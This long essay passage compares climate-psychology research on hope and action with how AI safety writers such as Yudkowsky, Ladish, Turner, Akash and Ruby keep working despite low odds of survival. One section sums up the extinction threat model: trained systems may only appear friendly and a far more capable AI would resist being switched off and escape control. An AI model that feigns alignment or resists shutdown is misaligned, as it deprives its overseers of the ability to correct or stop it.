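The largest experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

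The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. None of the 11 approaches, including a message that collective action works, increased tree planting.

Gloomy messages may make people talk and then give up, and Vlasceanu and colleagues mention helplessness as one possible explanation for the drop in tree planting. Participants may also have lost patience with the online survey, since the approaches that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time each approach took, some of the reduction remained, but five of the other approaches now seemed to increase tree planting. The experiment did not measure hope, so it shows the effect of gloomy messages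 but not whether a loss of hope contributed to it.

The number task at least measured real work, though only a few minutes of it. Only five of the 46 studies reviewed by Geiger and colleagues measured what people did. The others relied on intentions, general willingness or people's own reports. Geiger and colleagues found no clear difference between these methods, but five studies are too few to rule one out.

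*Hope and Fear*, a 2026 survey of more than 400 students in Northern California, found that far more students believed in collective action than reported taking part in it. While 86% agreed that it would help combat climate change or environmental damage, only 25% reported joining a climate protest and 18% an environmental organisation outside their college.

### Whether people hope because they act

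Thunberg's claim that hope follows action is harder to test, because researchers have to track people over time. In the most relevant study, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35. 151 described themselves as environmental activists or volunteers, and the other 90 formed a comparison group. They all filled in the same questionnaires, including a scale of hope about climate change, at the start, after six months and after a year.

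At the start, the activists and volunteers were no more hopeful than the others. Six months later, they scored 11 points higher on the hope scale than comparable people who had started with the same score. By the end of the year, the gap had shrunk to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Their distress about the climate also rose in the first six months and then fell. Their general wellbeing was still higher after a year.

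These results slightly favour Thunberg's view. The study did not assign people to activism, and 81% of the active group were white, compared with 44% of the other group. Only 127 people completed the third survey. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and for differences in age, gender, income, ethnicity and parents' education. They also calculated that an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be fairly large to explain the results. But the activists were already active when the study began. If activism makes people hopeful, it is odd that it had not already raised their hope by then, and that most of the gain had disappeared six months later.

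Researchers who talked to people at length often heard that hope comes from being active with others. *Learning from young people engaged in climate activism* (Nairn, 2019) reports this from a small group of young New Zealanders. Seeing others act may also give people hope. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* (2026), some participants said that the school strikes and other young campaigners gave them hope. *With a little help from my friends* (2025) found that environmental educators with more social support were also more hopeful about taking action, and suggests that this hope may explain why they were more engaged.

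Losing hope can also weaken the desire to act. One young person in a discussion group run by Thompson and colleagues used to want to do much more for the environment, "when I still felt, like, there was hope". This person then heard the news about 1.5°C, took it to be the tipping point, and felt a sense of doom. Nicholas and colleagues feared that Deep Adaptation would have roughly this effect. The despair rested on a mistake about the science, so correcting it might have helped more than a cheerful message.

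### Activists who stay and activists who leave

Hope as a practice already includes acting, so it makes little sense to ask whether it leads to action. It would be more useful to ask whether people who work for an aim whatever the odds keep going longer than people who need to believe they will win.

In 2022, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues interviewed 35 young volunteers from California climate groups for *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave* (2026). Eighteen were still active, and 17 had dropped out at least three months earlier. The researchers asked what had kept them involved and what had made staying involved difficult, then counted how many people in each group gave each answer. One of the themes was Macy's active hope, which the researchers described as learning to act whether or not one expects to succeed.

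Nine of the 18 people who stayed and nine of the 17 who left said they took action because it was the right thing to do, whether or not it would succeed. But eight of those who stayed said they were motivated by hope that their group could achieve its goals, compared with three of those who left. Six of those who left said that a lack of hope, or a feeling that breakdown would come whatever they did, had made it hard to go on, compared with one of those who stayed.

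Half of the people who left had the commitment, which is a problem for the view that commitment can replace expectation. Leavers were also more likely than stayers to say that hopelessness doesn't help, by eight to three, so agreeing with this did not keep them from leaving either.

These numbers are weak evidence. The researchers counted more than 60 different answers from 35 people, so some gaps of this size will appear by chance. Those who left were explaining a decision they had already made, and may have grown gloomier since. The interviews also show only whether people mentioned acting regardless of success, not whether they practised it every week, as Kaba recommends.

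Castiglione and colleagues conclude that people stay in a climate group when they believe it can make a difference and feel they belong in it. The evidence on belonging is good. Eight leavers complained of a lack of community, compared with three stayers, and five leavers mentioned personal conflicts, compared with no stayers. The evidence on believing the group can make a difference is less clear. Ten people in each group said a general belief in collective action had kept them involved, and celebrating wins, the habit Solnit recommends, was about equally common in both. Leavers and stayers differed more over strategy. Nine leavers had disagreed with how their group was trying to tackle climate change, compared with three stayers. One of these leavers had wanted to take on corporations, but the group was campaigning against leaf blowers.

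Some of those who left may have kept their hope but lost confidence in a particular plan. A person who practises active hope would go back to the first step and look for a better plan, and might well leave a group that wouldn't change its own. In the interviews, this person counts as a dropout. To find out whether the practice works, researchers would have to follow people after they leave and see whether they join another campaign.

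## AI safety writers look for a way to work at very poor odds (2022–23)

Climate campaigners who miss one target can still work to prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming. Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, see no similar partial success to work for, because the outcome they fear is extinction. They put humanity's chance of survival at a few per cent or less. In April 2022 one of the most pessimistic of them proposed a way to keep working at such odds. Many of his readers shared the aim but disliked the proposal, and some offered alternatives.

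### Why some researchers expect extinction

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Pessimists think training can reward a system for appearing friendly, and that the appearance may not last once the system becomes much more capable. A system far cleverer than people, with different goals, would have reason to stop them from switching it off, and might use up things they need to live. Its makers could not rehearse this safely, because the first real test would come with the first system able to take over. Researchers who study a system's inner workings might find a warning sign, but on this view nobody knows how to build a system without the fault. A company that pauses may only give a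 competitor the lead.

People who accept much of this argument still disagree about the odds. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, from April 2022, warned readers that there was no broad consensus and that they should think it through for themselves. In a survey about a year earlier, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for its pessimism, had put the chance that AI would go badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Even in this group, three of the five gave success about a 30% chance.

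### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was gloomier than most of his colleagues. On 1 April 2022 he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum he had started for people who want to reason better. The post drew more than 500 comments. Some readers hoped he was joking, because of the date and because the post ends with him assuring an anxious questioner that it is all an April Fool's joke. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that last exchange were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and Yudkowsky had talked about dying with dignity in several conversations in late 2021.

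He thought survival had become useless as a motive. If the chance is so small that people round it to zero, doubling it takes it "from 0% to 0%", which motivates nobody. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary of the post, describes two mistaken responses. Some people do nothing. Others convince themselves that something they can do makes survival likely, and this mistake distorts their other beliefs, so they make poor predictions about AI and silly decisions.

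Yudkowsky suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. One of his examples was the work of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside AI systems. Yudkowsky expected this work to produce, at best, a speculative warning that managers would ignore. He still thought humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had given the warning than if nobody had noticed the danger. He felt the same about MIRI's failure to solve alignment, and thought it would have been much sadder to reach the end wondering whether the problem was easy because nobody had seriously tried to solve it.

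So far, Yudkowsky's argument is quite close to Havel's. An effort can be worth making even if everybody dies, because of what it shows about the people who made it. But he then defines his unit of dignity entirely in terms of survival.

### The arithmetic of dignity

Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

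log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the chance of survival. With logarithms in base 2, the answer comes out in bits, and a project that doubles the odds adds one bit. Yudkowsky counts dignity in these bits. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1 in 999 to 1 in 499, which is almost exactly a doubling. Going from 50% to 67% changes them from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is also a doubling. Each is worth one bit.

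Yudkowsky gives no precise estimate, but suppose that humanity starts with a 0.1% chance and that people keep doubling the odds:

| Bits gained so far | Chance of survival | Percentage points added by the latest bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 7 | 11% | 5 |
| 10 | 51% | 17 |
| 11 | 67% | 17 |

The table shows why this might help someone's morale. The first few projects look worthless in percentage points, but in bits every project covers a tenth of the distance to an even chance. Ten doublings also sound like something a few hundred able people might manage, whereas raising 0.1% to 50% sounds absurd. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a text connected with Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering popular in the same circles, calls the problem "emotional underflow". A computer may round a very small number to zero, and people's feelings do something similar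 with small chances unless they are counted in bits.

The measure doesn't show how much each bit is worth. A bit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival when that chance is 0.1% and 17 points when it is 50%, so it saves about 167 times as many lives on average at 50%. People should therefore be willing to give up far more for a bit at 50% than at 0.1%.

Yudkowsky acts on this. He writes that he fought hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort made the most difference then. Now he is trying a little less hard and taking some time off. In effect, he uses percentage points to decide how hard to work and bits to feel that the work is worth doing. That is sensible, but the two measures are easy to confuse. In a later discussion, one commenter claimed that moving the chance from 0.1% to 0.1001% makes more of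 a difference than moving it from 51% to 51.0001%. Both changes add 0.0001 percentage points, so they matter equally to anyone who wants to live.

Bits can also mislead people who are choosing between a safe project and a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. One project is certain to double the odds. Another has a one in ten chance of raising survival to 50%, and otherwise does nothing. Each gains one bit on average, because the gamble has a one in ten chance of gaining about ten bits. Yet the safe project leaves humanity with a 0.2% chance of survival, and the gamble leaves it with about 5%. Calculating the overall chance first and then converting it to bits gives the correct value for the gamble, which is nearly six bits. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this because it refers to humanity's overall odds, but someone who thinks of dignity as points to collect could badly undervalue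 the gamble.

Anyone who quotes a very low chance of survival should say whether it already includes the chance of having misunderstood the problem. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* distinguishes the chance given by a person's best model from the chance they should believe after allowing for errors in that model. If the model gives a 0.1% chance of survival, but there is a 20% chance that the model is mistaken and survival is then 30% likely, the overall figure is about 6%. Yudkowsky replies to this sort of hope by arguing that surprises are usually bad. If an engineer misunderstands rockets, the rocket explodes earlier than expected rather than flying further on less fuel. But when the chance of survival is only 0.1%, a bad surprise can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a good one can raise it by much more.

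The definition also makes Yudkowsky's view differ from Havel's. Havel thought a protest letter could make sense even if it failed, but measured in bits, a letter that changes nobody's chances is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's talk of how humanity will look on its tombstone suggests he cares about the record, but after extinction nobody will be left to read it, and he doesn't share Havel's belief that something remembers.

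Replacing the goal at all has a drawback. The 80-second summary compares it to trying to try, because someone who sets out to make an attempt will often settle for less than someone who sets out to succeed. The summary defends the change only as less of a distortion than believing that survival is likely. One well-liked comment on the post objected more forcefully. Its writer thought that, whatever the right actions were, helping humanity to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and said they would not work nearly as hard for it.

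### Why not assume the plan will work?

The most useful part of Yudkowsky's post is an argument about planning. An imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world. Critics say it is almost certainly doomed, but the questioner reasons that if they are right, everyone will die anyway, so there is nothing to lose by acting as if the scheme will work.

It can be reasonable to plan as though a hopeful assumption is true when there is no chance otherwise, as a stranded hiker with one match might plan for it to light. Yudkowsky objects that people don't stop at one assumption. Each time they run into another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false, and they don't keep track of how many such assumptions they have made.

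Suppose a researcher assumes that:

1. There are twenty years left before dangerous AI arrives.
2. Today's safety methods will still work on it.
3. The leading companies will share what they learn.
4. Governments will enforce the results.
5. The first serious failure will be small enough to learn from.

If a researcher's plan relies on several assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is 9% for two assumptions, 2.7% for three, 0.8% for four and 0.24% for five. A plan that relies on five may be excellent if they all hold, but the researcher has stopped thinking about the other 99.76% of cases, where different work might have done some good.

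Yudkowsky says that if there were ever a good case for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it "exactly one" time. He also objects more generally that people who plan for an imaginary world will miss real opportunities. He thinks that if people do survive, it will be because something unexpected went right and somebody was in a position to use it. For the same reason, he would not lie to the public to keep them calm. If good people lied whenever it seemed useful, nobody could believe them when a real opportunity came.

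Nearly every serious plan needs several things to go right, and the arithmetic doesn't rule such plans out. A researcher can work on the second item of the list while knowing that the other four may fail, and will then notice if another project has a 1% chance instead of 0.24%. Yudkowsky objects to forgetting the combined probability, which is easy to do but also easy to avoid by writing the assumptions down and multiplying their probabilities.

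He goes too far when he corrects for optimism. If a scheme in an untested field looks 40% likely to work, he says, its real chance is 0%, and even one that looked certain to him might have only a 50% chance. His reasons are mostly comparisons with rocketry and computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. The comparisons justify a discount, perhaps a large one, but he doesn't support this particular discount with a record of how past schemes turned out. Under a rule that turns 40% into 0%, hardly any news short of a near-certain solution could make someone more hopeful.

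### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, accepted the goal of raising humanity's log odds but objected to calling it "dying with dignity." In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he wrote that most people associate the phrase with a terminally ill patient choosing to end their life, someone who is peaceful and has stopped fighting. He found the image depressing, and later added that a leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky say all plans would fail had hurt their motivation.

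His alternative came from a conversation in which Eli Rose brought up Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which each player draws from their own deck. An "out" is a card that would rescue a losing player. Suppose a player has 40 cards left, and drawing either of two would win her the game if she attacks now. If she defends, she will still lose, one turn later. A player who hates to lose badly will defend, but a good player attacks even though she will lose 95 times in 100, because the other five are the only games she can still win.

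For AI, Ladish says, playing to one's outs mostly means looking for them. People could search for alignment methods that might work, recruit unusually talented researchers or find policies that slow the race between companies. He admits that he doesn't know of any outs, so he works on things that one would probably require and hopes that somebody else will come up with one. Ladish says that Yudkowsky recommends the same thing in practice, but the two differ in how they feel about it. "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive," Ladish writes, and thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning.

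This is clearly hope without optimism, but it differs from Havel's. Ladish hopes for victory, and he values hope because it keeps him working, which puts him closer to Macy. He was very confident that the talk of dignity was bad for him, fairly confident that the card game was useful to people like him, and not at all sure about everyone else.

The commenters' main objection was that a Magic player knows her deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One of them wanted readers to imagine somebody screaming this at them until they felt it in their bones. People who play only to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. Suppose a drastic plan has a 2% chance of success but would halve a 5% chance of survival by routes nobody has thought of yet. The plan looks like the only hope left to its author, but it lowers humanity's overall chance by half a percentage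 point.

Another commenter pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few desperate readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish agreed this was a fair worry but replied that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not reassuring, because the cult botched the attack in several ways and still killed more than a dozen people.

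Yudkowsky's framing has some advantage here. He argues that extreme and unethical acts would not really save the world, so there is no reason to break one's principles, and the word "dignity" suggests restraint, whereas "outs" suggests a desperate gamble. One commenter defended the framing differently, arguing that when two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can often still tell which is more dignified and choose on that basis. This works only if people's sense of dignity matches the odds of survival, but a solemn, hopeless gesture can also look very dignified.

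### Turner on feeling doomed

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued against using dignity points for motivation. Even supposing that alignment is very unlikely to be solved in time, he asked why anyone should be miserable about it, and said he knew of no theorem requiring a rational person to be glum. He argued that people have learned from stories that if there is no happy ending, they must be in a tragedy and should slump as its characters do, but people are not in a story. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice for people frightened by AI, quotes him as saying that they can assess the situation and do whatever "makes us strongest and happiest".

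Turner is surely right that there is no such theorem, since two people can agree on a probability and be in very different moods. He comes closest to Havel here, but they separate state of mind from odds for different purposes. Turner wants people to feel and work better, while Havel says nothing about happiness. A miserable person who keeps working because the work is good is fully hopeful in Havel's sense.

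People may not be able to choose another mood, and it may be unwise to try. Macy would have warned them against pushing the distress away. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* offers a compromise, arguing that gloomy feelings can be useful only when they concern something a person can affect. It therefore recommends that someone who has just become much more pessimistic "feel that hit" and then go back to choosing the best available action.

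The same post argues that the best action may still be worth a great deal. If survival would lead to a future a thousand times as valuable as everything on Earth today, then adding a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth one whole Earth. This is an ordinary expected value calculation and doesn't require the concepts of bits or dignity. But the result is only as reliable as its inputs. When the effect of one person's work is so small and uncertain, it may be hard to know whether it is positive at all, and with so valuable a future at stake, work that lowers the chance of survival could do enormous harm.

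Yudkowsky and Turner may disagree less than they seem to. In a later post, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes journalists who ask how he copes and want a story about a tortured soul. He decided not to be that character because he thought going insane over the end of the world would be a boring cliché and "beneath my dignity". Like Turner, he doesn't think the odds have to determine his state of mind, and he thinks the script of going insane comes from bad fiction. But dignity appeals to him more than happiness as a reason to reject that script.

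### Fighting without hope

In March 2023 a writer called Akash took these separations further. Many people he knew were working on projects that they thought would probably fail, and struggled to stay motivated. In *Fighting without hope*, he separates three things that usually go together:

- **Epistemic hope** is thinking that a plan is likely to work and to have a meaningful effect.
- **Emotional hope** is feeling good about the plan, whatever one's forecast.
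- **Effort** is the time, energy and resources one puts into it.

Alice, Bob and Carol all work hard. Alice thinks her plan has an 80% chance of success and feels good about it. Bob and Carol each give their own plans less than 10%. Bob is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on such a difficult problem, while Carol is frustrated with herself, her colleagues and perhaps her whole civilisation.

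Akash is most interested in Carol. He allows that she may keep trying because she thinks fighting is dignified or has something to protect, or just as easily out of habit, to impress her friends, or because she has nothing better to do. He uses her to explain why outsiders thought MIRI had given up when its staff were still doing research and training newcomers. Yudkowsky had announced that he had no epistemic hope, in a tone that suggested he had no emotional hope either, and readers assumed that MIRI's staff had stopped trying too.

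Akash's three terms, Alice, Bob and Carol, help clarify the other writers' positions. Ladish wants to be Bob and thinks that talk of dying turns people into Carol. Turner wants Carol to see that her low forecast doesn't oblige her to feel bad. Yudkowsky wants to keep Bob and Carol from raising their forecasts without evidence, which would turn them into Alice.

Havel's hope doesn't match any of the three, because Akash's scheme has no separate category for the judgement that the work is worth doing. Havel would say that Carol has hope, even on her worst days, if she works because she has something to protect, but not if she works to impress her friends. Akash counts both as "effort", which is useful for getting through a bad week but leaves out her reason for working, which might matter most over ten years.

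The title is also a little misleading, because the meaning of "hope" has changed again. Macy would call what Carol does active hope, provided that she knows what she wants and takes steps towards it, while Akash calls it having no hope. Cardiff University's *On Hope and Despair (Part I)* resolves most of this difference by separating hoping for an outcome from being hopeful about its chances. Carol presumably hopes that humanity will survive, but she isn't hopeful about its chances.

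Akash shows such people exist and says he sometimes feels like Carol. He doesn't show how long they keep going, and some of the Californian climate volunteers quit despite a similar commitment. He seems aware of the difficulty, since he ends by asking readers how people find motivation without hope and says he really wants to know. His own list includes the company of people he admires, curiosity, and remembering Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. He also suggests checking whether low motivation is a sign of a problem with his plan, which is the suggestion most likely to stop somebody from spending years on a bad plan.

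The answers varied. One reader recommended an older kind of heroism, in which the hero gets back up after being knocked down but still loses. Another, who works in health care in Uganda, prays, meditates and plays a board game with his wife, but he added that he doesn't really have the problem because he sees the results of his work directly. A third said that anarchists had had no hope since 1936 but had never stopped fighting.

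### Similar ideas, different sources

In their posts, Ladish and Akash draw on a card game, colleagues and Yudkowsky, and don't mention Havel, Macy or Solnit. Other people in the discussion quoted Isaac Asimov, Dylan Thomas and a Japanese swordsman, and argued about what the hero of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction would have done. For a reading about facing the end of the world at the Bay Area's Secular Solstice in December 2022, Clara Collier chose C. S. Lewis on the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted people to be working, teaching or chatting over a pint when the bomb came, not huddled together in fear of it. Macy had responded to the same fear by getting people to talk about it.

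The passage closest to Havel is by Duncan Sabien, in "A Way to Be Okay", which Scammell and DivineMango also quote. Sabien suggests that people define victory as "I did the best that I could throughout", given what they had and where they were. Human extinction would still be a very great tragedy, but it could not destroy their sense of who they are. Like Havel, he holds that the worth of the effort does not depend on the result. Scammell and DivineMango describe the idea as Stoic, and the ancient Stoics are a more likely source than Havel. The idea has a familiar weakness, because people are generous when judging whether they did their best, and someone who has won by this standard has little reason to ask whether their project was useful.

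*I have hope* is a reply to someone who had written "I believe that we will win". Its author is grateful but can't believe it, and doesn't think hope requires it. The reply defines hope as thinking that winning is possible and worth making more likely. This adds a judgement of worth, which is the part Havel cared about, to the philosophers' standard account. The definition still depends more on the odds than Havel's did, because it excludes work that couldn't make winning more likely.

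The writers may still have known Havel's line about hope, which appears on posters and is easy to absorb without remembering the source. But they also had an obvious reason to arrive at similar ideas on their own. Anyone who expects to fail and wants to keep working needs a reason to work that doesn't depend on the odds of success, and there are a limited number of ways to find one.

Some people also found a smaller aim to pursue alongside preventing extinction, even though extinction seems to leave no room for partial success. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a sequel to the quick guide, treats what to believe, do, pay attention to and feel as separate questions. Its writer had become a parent and did not know whether the child would live to be a teenager. The writer's wife had already answered one of the questions in a letter to their daughter. She wrote that she couldn't promise her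 a good world, or one that would last much longer, but hoped they could give her a good childhood.

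## How the activists' idea of hope reached AI safety (2023–2026)

Ladish, Turner and Akash found ways to keep working despite poor odds without citing any climate activist. But some people on LessWrong had read the activists' books and recommended them to others. Two comments on the forum are the clearest cases of borrowing. Most later AI safety writing that sounds like Macy or Solnit seems to have other sources.

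### Advice from a climate activist

One reader of Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity wrote that it had brought them to tears. This reader guessed that expecting doom was badly hurting 10% to 40% of AI researchers, and wanted guidance on mental health, partly because misery makes researchers less productive. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a climate group whose members go to jail on purpose, replied that climate activists had already produced plenty of such guidance. The activist recommended Solnit's *Hope in the Dark* and Macy and Johnstone's *Active Hope*.

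The activist thought society might collapse within ten years. So many members had become too depressed to do anything that depression was now one of the main threats to the campaign. The movement had responded with task forces and training, and members asked themselves some practical questions:

- Which of the useful jobs do I find most rewarding?
- What distinguishes the actions that gave me energy from the ones that harmed me?
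- What would have to change for me to carry on for at least another decade?
- What can I do to keep other people from giving up?

An alignment researcher could use these questions unchanged. The activist also said the movement had found optimism neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that leads people to act, which is Macy and Johnstone's view. The activist offered no evidence beyond an impression that the effort was working. The interviews with Californian climate volunteers give some reason for doubt, since those who stayed were more likely than those who left to say they hoped their group could reach its goals.

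In another discussion, a commenter suggested Macy's despair work, which they said had helped American groups campaigning for a nuclear test ban. The first test ban treaty dates from 1963, fifteen years before Macy's first public workshop, so the commenter must have meant a later campaign for a complete ban. They said people had since adapted the work for climate change and rainforests, and were sure people could adapt it for AI too. They listed some handbooks and warned readers to filter out the 1970s vocabulary.

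The habit of debate is probably a bigger obstacle than vocabulary. LessWrong's users like to question each other's claims, while people in Macy's circle only listen. Researchers could still take turns finishing a sentence about what they fear and argue about the odds afterward. The commenter proposed an adaptation but didn't describe anyone trying one.

Neither suggestion seems to have had much influence on the advice that circulated. In April 2023 Scammell and DivineMango updated their collection for people frightened by AI, which draws mostly on the community's own posts. In one of these, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tells readers to treat despair and hopelessness as a reminder, because "those are feelings you can only get from something worth saving". This is quite close to Macy's view that distress about the world shows people what they care about, but someone could reach that idea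 without reading her.

### Soares and "active hope"

A 2025 interview was titled "How to Stop an AI Apocalypse: Nate Soares on Superintelligence and Active Hope". The host's introduction doesn't use the phrase "active hope", and it quotes Soares only on how much easier things would be if AI were a genie that did exactly what people wished for. The phrase therefore seems to be the host's, and it isn't evidence that Soares has read Macy.

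The activists' idea of hope suits Soares fairly well. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) is a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. In it, Soares says he mourned when he first understood the problem, on what he thinks was Thanksgiving Day in 2012, and that he doesn't lose much sleep over it now. He puts no hope in alignment research, because he thinks people will get only one try at an AI powerful enough to escape their control. He wants an international agreement to stop the race to build AI that is smarter than humans, and he cites as a precedent the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer.

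"I'm not here saying we're going to die," Nate Soares told Bateman. This makes his message a warning in Solnit's sense. The title of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is also a warning, because it is conditional. Their last chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope", and Bateman notes that they end the book by saying they hope they are wrong.

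Hoping for a treaty fits the idea of hope as a practice because people can work toward one, for example by writing to a politician, and Soares spends his time on this. Hoping that the argument for extinction is wrong doesn't fit, because people who hope so are like Jensen's plane passenger and can do nothing to make it wrong.

### Ruby's case against "there's a chance"

In April 2025, the LessWrong writer Ruby published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, which rejects one kind of hope but recommends much of what Macy taught. Ruby compares the situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness and no known treatment, except that everybody has the illness. He refuses to find hope "because 'there's a chance'". He thinks humanity is in danger because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and he doesn't want to join them.

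He also refuses to stop thinking about the danger, which leaves him with a lot of unpleasant feelings. He thinks people can legitimately change such feelings by making their beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, but not by adopting a comforting falsehood or distracting themselves so thoroughly that they might as well believe one. Otherwise he advises them to let the feelings be, and he has a reminder to do so tattooed on his wrist. He bases this advice on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to tolerate painful feelings while they act on what they value, and on related treatments.

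Ruby then argues for action. If a fire burned $999,000 of your million dollars, he says, you wouldn't burn the last $1,000. He thinks people should enjoy what they can now and keep working for the future. He calls his own work "creating space for miracles". It probably won't help, in his view, but if something goes unexpectedly well, it may leave people better prepared to use the opportunity. He wonders whether the chance of such luck is 3% or 5%. Even that convinces him that a good person wouldn't quit and retire to the countryside, which is roughly what Kingsnorth did.

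So Ruby has an aim and keeps acting for it despite very poor odds. He objects to people who take comfort in a small chance, and Macy and Johnstone wouldn't defend them either.

Ruby worries that such people may be fooling themselves. He recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. If that is right, someone who says 3% and still works twelve hours a day may believe at gut level that the chance is much higher. Ruby thinks dignity points could help, because a person can honestly expect to earn one. A person can also honestly expect to complete the small step at the end of active hope. For example, a campaigner who puts the chance of a treaty at 3% can be 90% sure of getting a meeting with her representative. However, the 70% figure comes only from Ruby's memory of a remark, and nobody seems to have tested it.

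In a companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby reviewed nine other responses, most of them from his own community. He objected to C. S. Lewis's essay because Lewis treats the atomic bomb as something that either comes or doesn't, whereas ordinary people in democracies can lobby governments and companies about AI. He then used an AI research tool to search for advice from the wider world on grief and anticipatory grief. He found nothing new to him, but came away with two books about people who had terminal cancer in their thirties. He guessed that civilisation has produced so little useful advice because the main religions promise an afterlife.

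Neither post mentions Macy, Solnit or the climate movement. The omission is understandable, because Ruby had searched for advice on grief and Macy's handbooks are mostly about activism. But Ruby was looking for this sort of advice and still missed the activists' idea, which is good evidence that it had not spread far in AI safety by the spring of 2025. Ruby had arrived at "accept the feeling, then act" through therapy.

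### "I believe that we will win"

In December 2025, AI safety people in Berkeley held their Secular Solstice, whose theme was that humanity would probably not survive. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *Little Echo* that during the event he thought, "I believe that we will win." He notes that the line comes from an advertisement for the American men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team did not win.

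Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, doesn't believe the sentence as a forecast. He says that the odds are against humanity, that it loses by default, and that he acts accordingly. He has a family he adores and other things he could enjoy, but most days he still sits down to explain the latest events. This is very close to Kaba's discipline, except that she does seem to expect to win.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's LessWrong post pointed to a distinction that helps make sense of his two beliefs. It comes from Anna Salamon, who has run workshops on clear thinking in California. She once asked volunteers to write down something they believed, planning to discuss how the world would look if it were true or false. They wrote "the environment" and "kindness". At first she thought they had misunderstood what beliefs are, but she later decided that people use the word for two useful activities. They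 predict, and they "believe in" things they want to invest in. A person can do both at once. Havel's certainty that something makes sense is much closer to believing in something than to predicting.

Another commenter suggested why people might nonetheless claim to be sure of winning. In the commenter's example, some friends want to start a band, and each will stay only while they think the chance of success is at least 50%. They put it at 70% if everyone stays and near zero if anyone leaves. Since estimates fluctuate, each fears that someone else's will fall below 50%, so the band may never start. If they all announce that they are certain to succeed, leaving becomes embarrassing and they can trust each other. But the announcement may mislead anyone who lends them money, and they may all stay after privately concluding that the band is hopeless. One reply was that people can make explicit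 agreements instead, such as promising to stay for a year, which would commit the friends without exaggeration.

The person who defined hope as a possibility worth working for was also replying to Mowshowitz. This writer could believe in the rain outside and the jacket they ought to put on, but found it hard to really believe in data centres or billions of deaths, even though the logic persuaded them. They described their attempt at a career in AI safety as a ritual. A practice may help someone like this because they can keep to it on days when neither the danger nor the hope feels real.

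### Apocaloptimism

Many more people probably encountered the subject in a cinema or on Netflix. In March 2026, Focus Features released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father, and the film follows his attempt to find out what AI might do.

In the Toronto Life interview *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he defines apocaloptimism as "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". He rejects the choice between AI that ends the world and AI that saves it. He argues that people have a say in how technology shapes their lives, and therefore a responsibility, so the worst thing they can do is call themselves powerless against the big technology companies.

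Roher uses Kaba's word "discipline" for a way of seeing, and a person could acknowledge both awe and anxiety without ever acting. His remarks about responsibility come closer to hope as a practice, though they don't specify an aim. When he rejects the choice, he also confuses certainty about the outcome with the outcome itself. He is right to reject certainty about either ending, as Solnit does, but humanity will either survive or not, and a person can't avoid that by holding both feelings at once.

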